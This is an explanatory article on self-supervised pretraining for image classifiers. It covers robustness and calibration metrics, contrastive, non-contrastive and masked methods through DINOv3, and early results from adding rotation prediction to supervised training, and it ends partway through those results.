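# Self-supervised pretraining and its effect on the robustness and uncertainty of vision models

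## What do robustness and uncertainty mean for an image classifier, and how are they measured?

Self-supervised pretraining trains an image-recognition model on tasks built from the images themselves, such as predicting how far a photograph has been rotated, so nobody has to label the images. In supervised training, the usual alternative, people first label each image with what it shows, and the model learns to reproduce the labels. Both methods produce models that recognise new images well if those images resemble the training images, but the images a model receives in use often do not. For example, a tumour classifier may receive tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and an animal classifier may receive a photograph of a car.

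A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use. *Robustness* is the degree to which a model stays accurate under such a shift, or when the data is damaged in some other way. *Uncertainty* concerns how confident the model is and whether that confidence helps reveal mistakes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes the danger as silent failure. For example, a medical model that is wrong but highly confident never flags the case for a doctor. Both terms cover several properties, and a model can have one without the others, so the meaning of a claim that self-supervised pretraining "improves robustness" depends on what the researchers measured.

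### Encoder, head and evaluation

An image classifier takes in pixels and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Most of the computation happens in the *encoder*, a neural network that turns the image into a feature vector, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. A small *head*, usually a single linear layer, turns that vector into one score per class. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores, giving probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the model's *confidence*.

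Supervised training adjusts the encoder and head together until the predictions match the human labels. The field mostly uses two labelled datasets. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

*Pretraining* is a first training stage, with or without labels, that produces an encoder for reuse on later tasks. A self-supervised encoder has no head for the classes of interest after pretraining, so researchers must attach a classifier before they can measure accuracy. The common choice that takes the least compute is a *linear probe*, in which they freeze the encoder and train only a linear head on its features. *Nearest-neighbour evaluation* trains nothing. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) uses a version that classifies a test image by a vote among the labelled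 training images whose feature vectors are closest to its own, with closer neighbours counting for more. *Fine-tuning* continues training the encoder, together with its head, on the labelled task.

The first two protocols test the pretrained features unchanged, while fine-tuning lets the labelled data change them. The results can differ greatly. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) further trained a network pretrained with labels to resist deliberately misleading changes to CIFAR-10 images. It classified 57.4% of the altered images correctly when they tuned the whole network, and 46.6% when they tuned only the last layer.

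### Kinds of robustness

*Corruption robustness* concerns images that noise, blur, bad weather or compression has degraded. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as an average. Draw a corruption c from those common in practice, apply it to a test image x with true label y, and take the probability that the classifier f still answers correctly:

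corruption robustness = E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

*Adversarial robustness* replaces the average with a worst case. An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to the pixels that someone has computed in order to fool one particular classifier, and the measure is accuracy under the most damaging perturbation smaller than some budget b:

adversarial robustness = min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

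In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, an attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A network with ordinary training classified 96.0% of clean images correctly, but 0.0% of the perturbed ones. Accuracy on foggy or noisy images is a poor guide to how well a model will withstand an attacker.

Corruptions and adversarial perturbations are both *synthetic* shifts, because they involve altering existing images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reserve the term *natural* shift for test sets of unmodified images. These differ from the training set in ways such as the scenes they show, the lighting, and how the pictures were chosen.

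Some failures under natural shift come from a *spurious correlation*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* that sea turtles mostly appear in photographs of the sea and tortoises in photographs of land. A classifier can therefore separate the two by background alone, but it will then misname a turtle on a beach. Average accuracy hides the problem when such images are rare, so researchers split the test set into groups and report accuracy on the worst one. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) report that a model classifying land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa. They call this *subpopulation shift* because every region occurred in training and only the proportions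 changed. When the test groups are entirely new, such as an unseen hospital, the term is *domain generalisation*.

A classifier can also be robust to wrong labels in its training data, which is measured on clean test images. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced CIFAR labels at random, at eleven strengths from none to all, and summarised each method by the area under its curve of test error. Longer training increased test error because the network began to memorise the false labels. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, but its images can still be corrupted. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* therefore distinguishes corruption of the pretraining images from corruption of the images in the later task. One of its corruptions cuts images into patches and rearranges the patches in the same order for every image.

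### The test sets

Most comparisons of robustness draw on a handful of public collections.

- CIFAR-10-C: CIFAR-10 test images under algorithmic corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it as a small companion to ImageNet-C.
- ImageNet-C: the ImageNet validation images under 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-V2: 10,000 new photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered them by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
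- ImageNet-Sketch: 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each ImageNet class, which Wang and colleagues collected through image searches.
- ImageNet-R: 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, all of which fooled a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. The source is Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*.
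- ObjectNet: 50,000 photographs of objects that workers posed in their own homes, with backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints chosen at random. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, cover 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet.
- WILDS: ten datasets with shifts from real applications, among them tissue slides from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different camera traps. Some of the ten contain text, program code or molecules instead of images.

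A fall in accuracy on these sets shows a weakness in a model only if people can still recognise the pictures. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on the original ImageNet images and the new ones in ImageNet-V2, whereas Recht and colleagues found that classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points. How much of that loss reflects a real weakness is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis which estimated that the drop shrinks to 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the new images were selected. ImageNet-A separates weak models from each other very poorly because its images were filtered using a ResNet-50. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while more accurate ones improve steeply.

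A model that is robust on one test set may not be robust on another. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and concluded that robustness to synthetic shifts is at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed, showing that training on heavily distorted images cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. But in the same work, no such method helped much when models trained on North American shopfronts had to classify French ones. The two positions are closer than they sound, because artificial distortions mostly disturb texture and local detail, which is also where a painting differs from a photograph, but do nothing to prepare a model for unfamiliar buildings. An improvement on ImageNet-C is therefore evidence of robustness to corruptions, and perhaps to changes of style, but only weak evidence of robustness to other shifts.

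### Relative accuracy drop and effective robustness

Suppose a classifier gets 75% of ordinary test images right and 60% of shifted ones. The simplest summary is the *relative accuracy drop*, the measure in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*:

relative drop = (ordinary accuracy − shifted accuracy) / ordinary accuracy

Here the relative drop is 15/75, or 20%, and a smaller drop is better. The measure uses only the model's own two accuracies, so it doesn't account for the tendency of more accurate models to lose less. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-V2 follows ordinary ImageNet accuracy almost exactly, at 1.11 times the ordinary accuracy minus 20.2 points. A model on that line with 60% ordinary accuracy reaches 46.4% on the new images, a relative drop of about 23%. A model on the same line with 80% reaches 68.6%, a drop of about 14%. The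 second model looks far more robust by this measure, though both models perform just as their ordinary accuracy predicts.

*Effective robustness*, which Taori and colleagues introduced, removes that confounder. They plotted the shifted accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models against their ordinary accuracy, with both axes on a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of being right), and fitted a straight line. The line defines a function β that converts any ordinary accuracy into an expected shifted accuracy. For a model f, with acc₁ for ordinary and acc₂ for shifted accuracy,

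effective robustness ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose the trend line across models predicts 60% accuracy under shift for a model with 75% ordinary accuracy. If the model reaches 64%, its effective robustness is 4 percentage points, and its relative drop is 11/75, or about 15%. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that adding more training images of the same kind moves a model along the line but not above it.

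A model can have a high ρ and still perform poorly on shifted data. On a test with video frames, some networks trained against adversarial perturbations scored an average of 6.7 points above the line, but ResNet-50 versions of them were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report how much a method changes accuracy on shifted data. They call this change "relative robustness", a confusing name because it is unrelated to the relative accuracy drop.

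Measuring effective robustness also requires a clear trend between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on the shifted one, because that trend is the baseline. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, confirmed the trend for many datasets but found it weaker for some corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and for the hospital slides in WILDS. Comparisons are also harder when models were trained on different images. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the advantage of models trained on captioned web images shrinks once one controls for accuracy on test sets that resemble each model's training data, rather than on ImageNet alone. The same caution applies when comparing a self-supervised encoder trained on web images with a model trained on ImageNet.

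To score a model on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide its error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and average the ratios into a *mean corruption error*. A ResNet-50's score of 76.7 means that its errors averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, not that it misclassified 76.7% of the images. Other papers, such as *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), report plain average accuracy, which cannot be compared directly with mean corruption error.

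### Calibration and OOD detection

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The common summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting n predictions into bins of similar confidence, comparing average confidence with accuracy in each bin B, and weighting the gaps by the size of the bin:

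ECE = Σ (|B| / n) · | accuracy(B) − confidence(B) |

For example, a classifier might make 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. If 45 of the first 60 are right, their accuracy is 0.75, which is 0.15 below their confidence. If 24 of the other 40 are right, their accuracy is 0.6, which matches their confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

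Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were much more confident than accurate. Their simple remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides all class scores by one number chosen on held-out data, which changes the confidences but not the predicted classes. Because this small correction can change the ECE considerably, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares models before and after it. If a difference between models disappears after scaling, it reflected only a general tendency to over- or underconfidence.

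*OOD detection* is the separate task of flagging out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which here means images that do not belong to the training distribution or its classes. They need flagging because any class the model predicts for them may be meaningless. A detector scores how anomalous each image looks. The simplest score, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the negative of the classifier's confidence, and other detectors measure distances between feature vectors.

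The usual measure of a detector is the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the detector's threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a more anomalous score than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The *false positive rate at 95% true positives* uses a single threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts in-distribution images as the positives, so the threshold is set to accept 95% of them, and the rate is the share of OOD images that are also accepted. A lower rate is better. Swapping which group counts as positive can change this rate but doesn't change the AUROC.

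Both numbers depend heavily on the choice of OOD images. *AOE* (2026), a paper on detection, reports results for a method trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The method's AUROC is 84.37% against photographs of house numbers but 76.70% against CIFAR-10, whose images look much more like the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O to be a hard test of this sort. They chose 2,000 images of classes outside the standard ImageNet list, all of which a ResNet-50 had assigned to a listed class with high confidence.

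A classifier can be well calibrated and still detect OOD images poorly, and the reverse is also possible. If a classifier reports a confidence of 0.75 for every image and is right on 75% of ordinary test images, its ECE on those images is zero, but its AUROC is 50% because its confidence is the same for in-distribution and OOD images. If another classifier reports 0.99 for every in-distribution image and 0.98 for every OOD image, but gets only 60% of the in-distribution images right, its ECE is high, at 0.39. Its AUROC is still 100%, because detection depends only on the order of the scores. Real networks can come close to the second case. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, yet confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

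## How do self-supervised methods learn from images without labels?

A self-supervised method computes its training target from the image itself, and this target determines which properties of the image the encoder must represent and which it can ignore. Early methods altered an image, for example by rotating it, and trained a network to recognise the alteration. Most later methods either compare two altered copies of an image or predict parts of it hidden from the encoder. After pretraining, researchers discard any layers that served only the pretraining task.

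### Predicting rotations and patch positions

Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, turned each training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network to classify which of the four rotations it had received. If F_y is the probability that the network gives to rotation y, the loss for an image X is

loss(X) = −(1/4) Σ_y log F_y( X rotated by y )

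A network that gives each rotation a probability of 1/4 has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, and one that always gives the correct rotation a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

The position of a dog's head relative to its legs shows how the image was rotated, but texture alone doesn't, because a patch of fur or gravel looks much the same at all four angles. Gidaris and colleagues argue that the network has to find the main object, recognise its type, and compare its orientation with the one such objects usually have in photographs. Their maps of the network's activations were strongest around eyes, noses, tails and heads. But the network can also use cruder cues, such as a bright sky at the top of the picture, and it can't reliably tell the rotation of a photograph of a ball, which looks much the same at every angle.

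Rotation prediction also produces some features of little use for other tasks. Gidaris and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on features from different layers of a network trained to predict rotation, which had five blocks of layers. Features from the second block gave 89.8% accuracy and those from the last block gave 50.4%, probably because the last layers had specialised in rotation.

Other early tasks used the layout of an image. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to predict which of eight positions one patch occupied relative to a neighbouring patch. Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, shuffled nine tiles of an image into one of 1,000 chosen orders and trained a network to identify the order. Both tasks favour features that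 distinguish the parts of an object, since an ear and a paw belong in different places.

All these tasks can have *shortcuts*, simple cues that reveal the answer. A line that continues from one patch to the next reveals their relative position, so Doersch and colleagues left a gap of about half a patch between them and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. To their surprise, the network still found a shortcut in some images. Some camera lenses shrink one colour channel slightly towards the centre of the picture, and the resulting colour fringes show where in the picture a patch came from. Removing colour information from the patches fixed most of this problem.

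Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, measured how much a shortcut can harm the features a network learns. They added a small arrow to CIFAR-10 images before rotating them, so that a network could predict the rotation from the arrow alone. A linear classifier on the resulting features was 17.8% accurate, compared with 81.8% when the images had no arrow. They then trained a second network to alter the images slightly so that the rotation was harder to predict. It learned to erase the arrow, and accuracy recovered to 76.8%. Real photographs contain similar cues, such as upright text in watermarks. Some shortcuts are useful, though, such as a dog's eyes, which make the rotation easy to predict and also help to identify the dog.

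### Contrastive learning

In *contrastive learning*, the encoder learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of one image and dissimilar features for copies of different images. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a widely used version called SimCLR. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of N images and make two *views* of each one by cropping it at random, resizing the crop, sometimes flipping it, distorting its colours and blurring it.
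2. Pass all 2N views through the encoder to obtain a feature vector h for each.
3. Pass each h through a *projection head*, a small network with one hidden layer, to obtain a shorter vector z.
4. Compute the loss from the vectors z, and adjust the encoder and projection head to reduce it.

Two views i and j of the same image form a *positive pair*, and views of the other images in the batch are *negatives*. The loss for a positive pair is

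ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite vectors to 1 for vectors that point the same way. The sum covers every view except i, and the *temperature* τ is a positive number that researchers choose. This is the usual classification loss for picking the partner of view i from all the other views in the batch.

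Suppose view i has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and of 0.1 and 0.0 to two negatives. At a temperature of 0.5, the three exponentials are e^1.8 = 6.05, e^0.2 = 1.22 and e^0 = 1. The partner's share of the total is 6.05/8.27, or 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials are about 8,103, 2.7 and 1, so the partner's share is 0.9995 and the loss is about 0.0005.

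At a low temperature, easy negatives therefore have almost no effect, and most of the training signal comes from negatives that look very similar to view i. If the first negative had a similarity of 0.8 instead of 0.1, the loss at a temperature of 0.1 would rise from 0.0005 to 0.31. At a temperature of 0.5, it would only rise from 0.31 to 0.69.

Writing the logarithm of the fraction as a difference shows that the loss has two parts:

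ℓ(i, j) = −sim(z_i, z_j)/τ + log Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ)

The first part falls as the two views of an image become more similar, and the second falls as different images move apart. In 2020 Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola named the corresponding properties *alignment* and *uniformity*, and proposed a measure of each for vectors of length 1:

alignment loss = E ‖z − z⁺‖², over positive pairs

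uniformity loss = log E exp(−2‖z − z′‖²), over random pairs of images

With very many negatives, the contrastive loss provably rewards vectors that are the same for both views of an image (alignment) and spread evenly over the surface of a sphere (uniformity). An encoder that gave every image the same vector would have a perfect alignment loss of 0, but its uniformity loss would also be 0, which is the worst possible value. Uniformity makes the encoder preserve information that tells images apart, while alignment removes whatever differs between two views of the same image.

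The choice of augmentations affects which image properties a network can use to match views. Chen and colleagues found that if cropping is the only augmentation, the network can match views by colour, since crops of one photograph mostly share a colour distribution that other photographs don't have. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut, so the network has to use other properties, such as shape. In a later replication, SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.9% to 40.3% when all augmentations except cropping were removed.

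Doing better on the contrastive task doesn't guarantee better features. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a model trained without scaling its vectors to length 1 picked the right partner 92.1% of the time, but a linear probe on its features reached only 57.0% accuracy. With scaling and a temperature of 0.1, the model picked the right partner less often, 87.8% of the time, but its linear probe reached 64.4%.

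SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, so it needs very large batches. Momentum Contrast (MoCo), from He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, avoids this by keeping a queue of vectors from recent batches. Each step adds the newest vectors to the queue and removes the oldest. But the encoder changes during training, so old vectors would soon stop being comparable with new ones. MoCo therefore uses a second encoder, which changes slowly, to produce the vectors in the queue. If θ_q holds the weights of the main encoder and θ_k those of the slow one, each step sets

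θ_k ← m θ_k + (1 − m) θ_q

With the default m of 0.999, the slow *momentum encoder* moves a thousandth of the way towards the main encoder at each step. An earlier design stored a vector for every training image and refreshed it only when that image came up again. A linear probe on this design was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than one on MoCo, and He and colleagues attribute the gap to the design's mixture of old and new vectors.

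### Avoiding collapse without negatives

Negatives take up memory, and they also make the loss push apart similar images, such as two photographs of the same breed of dog. But an encoder trained only to make two views of an image agree can do so perfectly by giving every image the same vector. This failure is called *collapse*, and several methods prevent it without explicit negatives.

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, began with an odd observation. A linear probe on a randomly initialised network was 1.4% accurate on ImageNet. When they trained a second network to predict the outputs of the random one, a probe on the second network reached 18.8%. Their method, BYOL, turns this into a continuous process. An *online* network receives one view of an image, and a small extra network called the *predictor* tries to predict the output of a *target* network for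 the other view. The loss is

2 − 2 · cos( prediction, target output )

Training adjusts only the online network and its predictor. The target network is a slow-moving average of the online network, as in MoCo. The complete method reached 72.5% accuracy after 300 passes through the data. Accuracy fell to 0.2% without the predictor, and to 0.3% when the target was an exact copy of the current online network.

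Grill and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why the online vector doesn't collapse to a constant. The best possible predictor outputs the average target vector given the online vector, so its error is the variance that remains in the target once the online vector is known. Discarding information from the online vector can't reduce that variance. A constant online vector provides no information about the target, so collapse is unstable when the predictor is good and the target carries some information.

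*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed that the moving average is unnecessary. Its method, SimSiam, passes both views through the same encoder and applies a predictor to one of them. It also uses a *stop-gradient*, which treats the other view's output as a fixed target while computing the update. SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy with a linear probe. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, all outputs became the same, and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

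BYOL can also learn without a moving average if its predictor learns faster. Grill and colleagues reached 66.5% this way, although BYOL had failed without that change. The predictor seems to need to keep up with the encoder, but the exact reason is less clear. Chen and He suggest that SimSiam implicitly alternates between estimating a target for each image and fitting the encoder to it. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) instead attributes the effect to a part of the gradient that pushes the outputs away from their average.

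*Barlow Twins* (2021) introduced a method that uses correlations between features instead of a predictor. Let C_ij be the correlation, across a batch, between feature i of the first view and feature j of the second. In the form that *BarlowRL* (2023) gives, the loss is

Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} C_ij²

The first term pushes each feature to agree across the two views. A feature with the same value for every image can't satisfy it, because it has no variation to correlate. The second term, weighted by λ, discourages different features from carrying the same information. It only removes correlations between pairs of features, so more complicated forms of redundancy can remain, as *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) discusses.

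SwAV, from *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020), groups images instead. It learns a set of *prototype* vectors, assigns each view to the prototypes it most resembles, and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from the other view's features. The assignments must divide each batch equally among the prototypes, so the network can't put every image in the same group. Images of two similar dogs can share a prototype, whereas SimCLR would push their features apart.

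DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), trains a *student* network to match the output of a *teacher* network, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. A softmax turns each network's scores into probabilities over many categories with no predefined meaning. To prevent collapse, DINO *centres* the teacher's scores by subtracting each category's average across images, and *sharpens* them by dividing by a low temperature.

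A small example shows why DINO needs both centering and sharpening. Suppose the teacher's scores in three categories are (5.0, 1.0, 0.2) for one image and (5.0, 0.8, 0.4) for another. With sharpening alone, both images get a probability of almost 100% in the first category. Centering subtracts each category's average score, which leaves (0, 0.1, −0.1) and (0, −0.1, 0.1). A softmax at a temperature of 1 would turn these into nearly equal probabilities for both images, which would teach the student little. At a temperature of 0.04, the first image gets 92% in the second category and the second image gets 92% in the third, so the student has a different target for each image.

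DINO also uses *multi-crop*, a technique from SwAV. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student receives both large crops and several small ones. To match the teacher, the student must infer from a small crop what the larger scene contains.

The different ways of preventing collapse lead to broadly similar accuracy. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) lists linear-probe results on ImageNet for a ResNet-50: 69.1% for SimCLR, 73.2% for Barlow Twins, 74.4% for BYOL, and 75.3% for both SwAV and DINO. Supervised training reached 79.3%. The gaps between the self-supervised methods may not come from the loss alone, because the methods also differ in augmentations and training length.

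### Masked image modelling

*Masked image modelling* hides parts of an image and trains a model to predict them. It became popular with the *vision transformer* (ViT), a network that cuts an image into small patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and computes a feature vector for each. A ViT usually also computes a vector called the *class token* to represent the whole image. Leaving out a few patches is easy in a ViT.

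The masked autoencoder (MAE) hides 75% of the patches. Its encoder receives only the visible ones, and a smaller network, the decoder, uses the resulting features to predict the missing pixels. If M is the set of hidden patches, x_p the true pixels of patch p and x̂_p the prediction, the loss is the mean squared error:

(1/|M|) Σ_{p in M} ‖x̂_p − x_p‖²

BEiT predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. The codes come from a fixed vocabulary that a separate network learned by compressing images, so the task resembles filling in missing words in a sentence.

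With both methods, the encoder has to keep details such as colour, texture and position because they help to fill in the gaps. Neither method rewards it for giving two views of an image the same features, so it has less reason to group images by what they show. Doersch and colleagues noted in 2015 that reconstruction methods tend to struggle with details such as random textures, which are hard to predict and carry little information about the object.

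For a medium-sized vision transformer, Scardecchia lists linear-probe accuracies of 56.7% for BEiT, 68.0% for MAE and 78.2% for DINO. Fine-tuning the whole network brought the three almost level, at 83.4%, 83.6% and 83.6%. The masked models evidently had access to much of the information needed for classification, but not in a form that a linear head could use. The result of comparing masked and contrastive models can therefore depend on whether researchers freeze the encoder.

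### DINOv2 and DINOv3

Masked prediction and agreement between views preserve different information, so later methods combined them. In iBOT, the student receives an image with some patches hidden, while the teacher receives the whole image. The student is trained to match the teacher's features for each hidden patch and, as in DINO, the teacher's class token for another view. Because the targets are learned features rather than raw pixels, the student doesn't have to reproduce every detail of a texture.

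DINOv2 applied this recipe to 142 million images. According to Scardecchia, it also replaced DINO's centring with SwAV's balanced assignment and added a KoLeo term, which spreads the features of a batch evenly over a sphere. This term directly rewards uniformity, although DINOv2 uses no contrastive loss.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled this up to a model with 6.7 billion parameters and a main dataset of about 1.7 billion images, which they selected automatically from 17 billion Instagram pictures. The loss for the first stage of training is

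L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 · L_KoLeo

During long training runs, the model kept improving at classifying whole images, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at segmentation, which means labelling each part of an image. The features of individual patches had become too similar to the class token and to unrelated patches, as the whole-image part of the loss gradually erased local information.

The remedy, *Gram anchoring*, uses an earlier version of the model whose patch features were still good. Let X_S be the matrix of patch features from the current student, with one row of length 1 for each patch, and X_G the same matrix from the earlier model. The additional loss is

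L_Gram = ‖ X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ ‖²

Each entry of X_S X_Sᵀ is the similarity between two patches. The features can keep changing, as long as patches that were similar in the earlier model stay similar and the others stay different. Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000.

DINOv3 trains without labels, but human choices still affect its data. Part of the dataset consists of images that resemble those in selected existing collections, and 10% of the training batches contain only ImageNet images.

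### What should the features keep and discard?

One of two opposing hypotheses about how these objectives affect robustness is that training with labels only encourages a network to learn features sufficient to identify the class, while objectives based on the image itself lead it to retain more. If a supervised network can tell turtles from tortoises by the sea in the background, also representing the shell does little to reduce its training loss. A contrastive network has to distinguish each turtle photograph from thousands of others, many of which may also show the sea, so its features are more likely to include something else that a classifier can use if the background changes.

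Scardecchia reports some evidence for this from a test of how closely the regions a vision transformer weights most match the outlines of objects. The overlap was 45.9% for a DINO model and 27.3% for a supervised one, where 100% would be a perfect match. ImageNet labels don't require a network to find outlines, and the supervised network represented them less clearly.

Supervised networks also retain information beyond the class. When Grill and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen ImageNet features for 12 other datasets, BYOL beat the supervised network on only seven. A classifier can also use the wrong information even when the features retain more of it. Two crops of a turtle photograph usually both contain some sea, so a contrastive loss rewards encoding the background as well as the animal, and a linear classifier can still rely on the background.

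By contrast, the second hypothesis is that a method that makes features invariant to its augmentations discards whatever those augmentations change. This should help when the test images vary in the same way, for example when they are blurred, but hurt when the task depends on the discarded property, as telling some birds apart depends on colour.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the loss removes information about augmentations by adding rotation and noise to SimCLR's augmentations, then training small networks to detect them from the features. Networks given the projection head's output detected rotation with 25.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%, while networks given the encoder's features reached 67.6%. For noise, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy was 59.6% from the head's output and 99.5% from the encoder's features. The loss therefore does remove this information, but mostly in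 the projection head, which researchers discard. A linear probe was also more than 10 percentage points more accurate on the encoder's features than on the head's output.

Methods also differ in how much they depend on their augmentations. Grill and colleagues found that removing colour distortion lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 22.2 points but BYOL's by only 9.1. They suggest that BYOL's training encourages it to keep any information that helps to predict the target, even when colour alone would be enough to match the views.

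The augmentations make it hard to test either hypothesis by comparing SimCLR with an ordinary supervised network. Chen and colleagues point out that the two differ in their augmentations and projection head as well as their loss. Stronger colour distortion raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% but lowered a supervised network's from 77.0% to 75.7%, so the best augmentation settings for one are not the best for the other.

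### How CLIP differs

CLIP also uses a contrastive loss, but it learns from images paired with captions from the web. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. An image and its caption form a positive pair, and the other captions in the batch are the negatives. Siméoni and colleagues class this as weakly supervised learning because the training signal comes from the text that accompanies the images. CLIP's robustness is therefore not direct evidence about self-supervised learning as defined here.

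Training on captions also favors different features. A caption such as "a turtle on a beach" trains the encoder to represent both the animal and its surroundings, which a class label would not. It provides much less signal about the pattern on the shell or the turtle's position in the image.

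## Does adding rotation prediction make a supervised classifier more robust?

A self-supervised task can serve as an *auxiliary task*, an extra objective that a network learns while it learns to classify from labels. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) added rotation prediction to the training of supervised classifiers. The classifiers became more robust to corrupted images, adversarial perturbations and wrong training labels, and better at detecting OOD images, while their accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

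Of the three robustness experiments, only the one on wrong labels involves pretraining. In the other two, the network learns classification and rotation prediction together from the start, with a correct human label for every image. These two experiments show what a self-supervised loss can add to supervised training, but they do not test how an encoder trained without labels would behave.

### The combined loss

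The network has one encoder and two heads. The classification head predicts the class as usual, while the rotation head receives the same kind of feature vector and predicts which of the four rotations the image has undergone. For an image x with label y, the loss is

L(x, y) = L_class(x, y) + 0.5 · L_rot(x)

L_class is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. L_rot is the rotation loss of Gidaris and colleagues.

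Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, so L_class is 0.22. If it gives the correct rotation a probability of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 for the four versions of the image, L_rot is 0.30. The total loss is 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.37. Training changes the encoder to reduce both losses, but L_rot doesn't use y.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet of twice the standard width on CIFAR images, using random cropping and mirroring. The baseline was the same network trained without the rotation loss.

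### Corrupted images

Adding rotation prediction raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over 19 corruptions at five severities each, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, which reduced the error by about a sixth.

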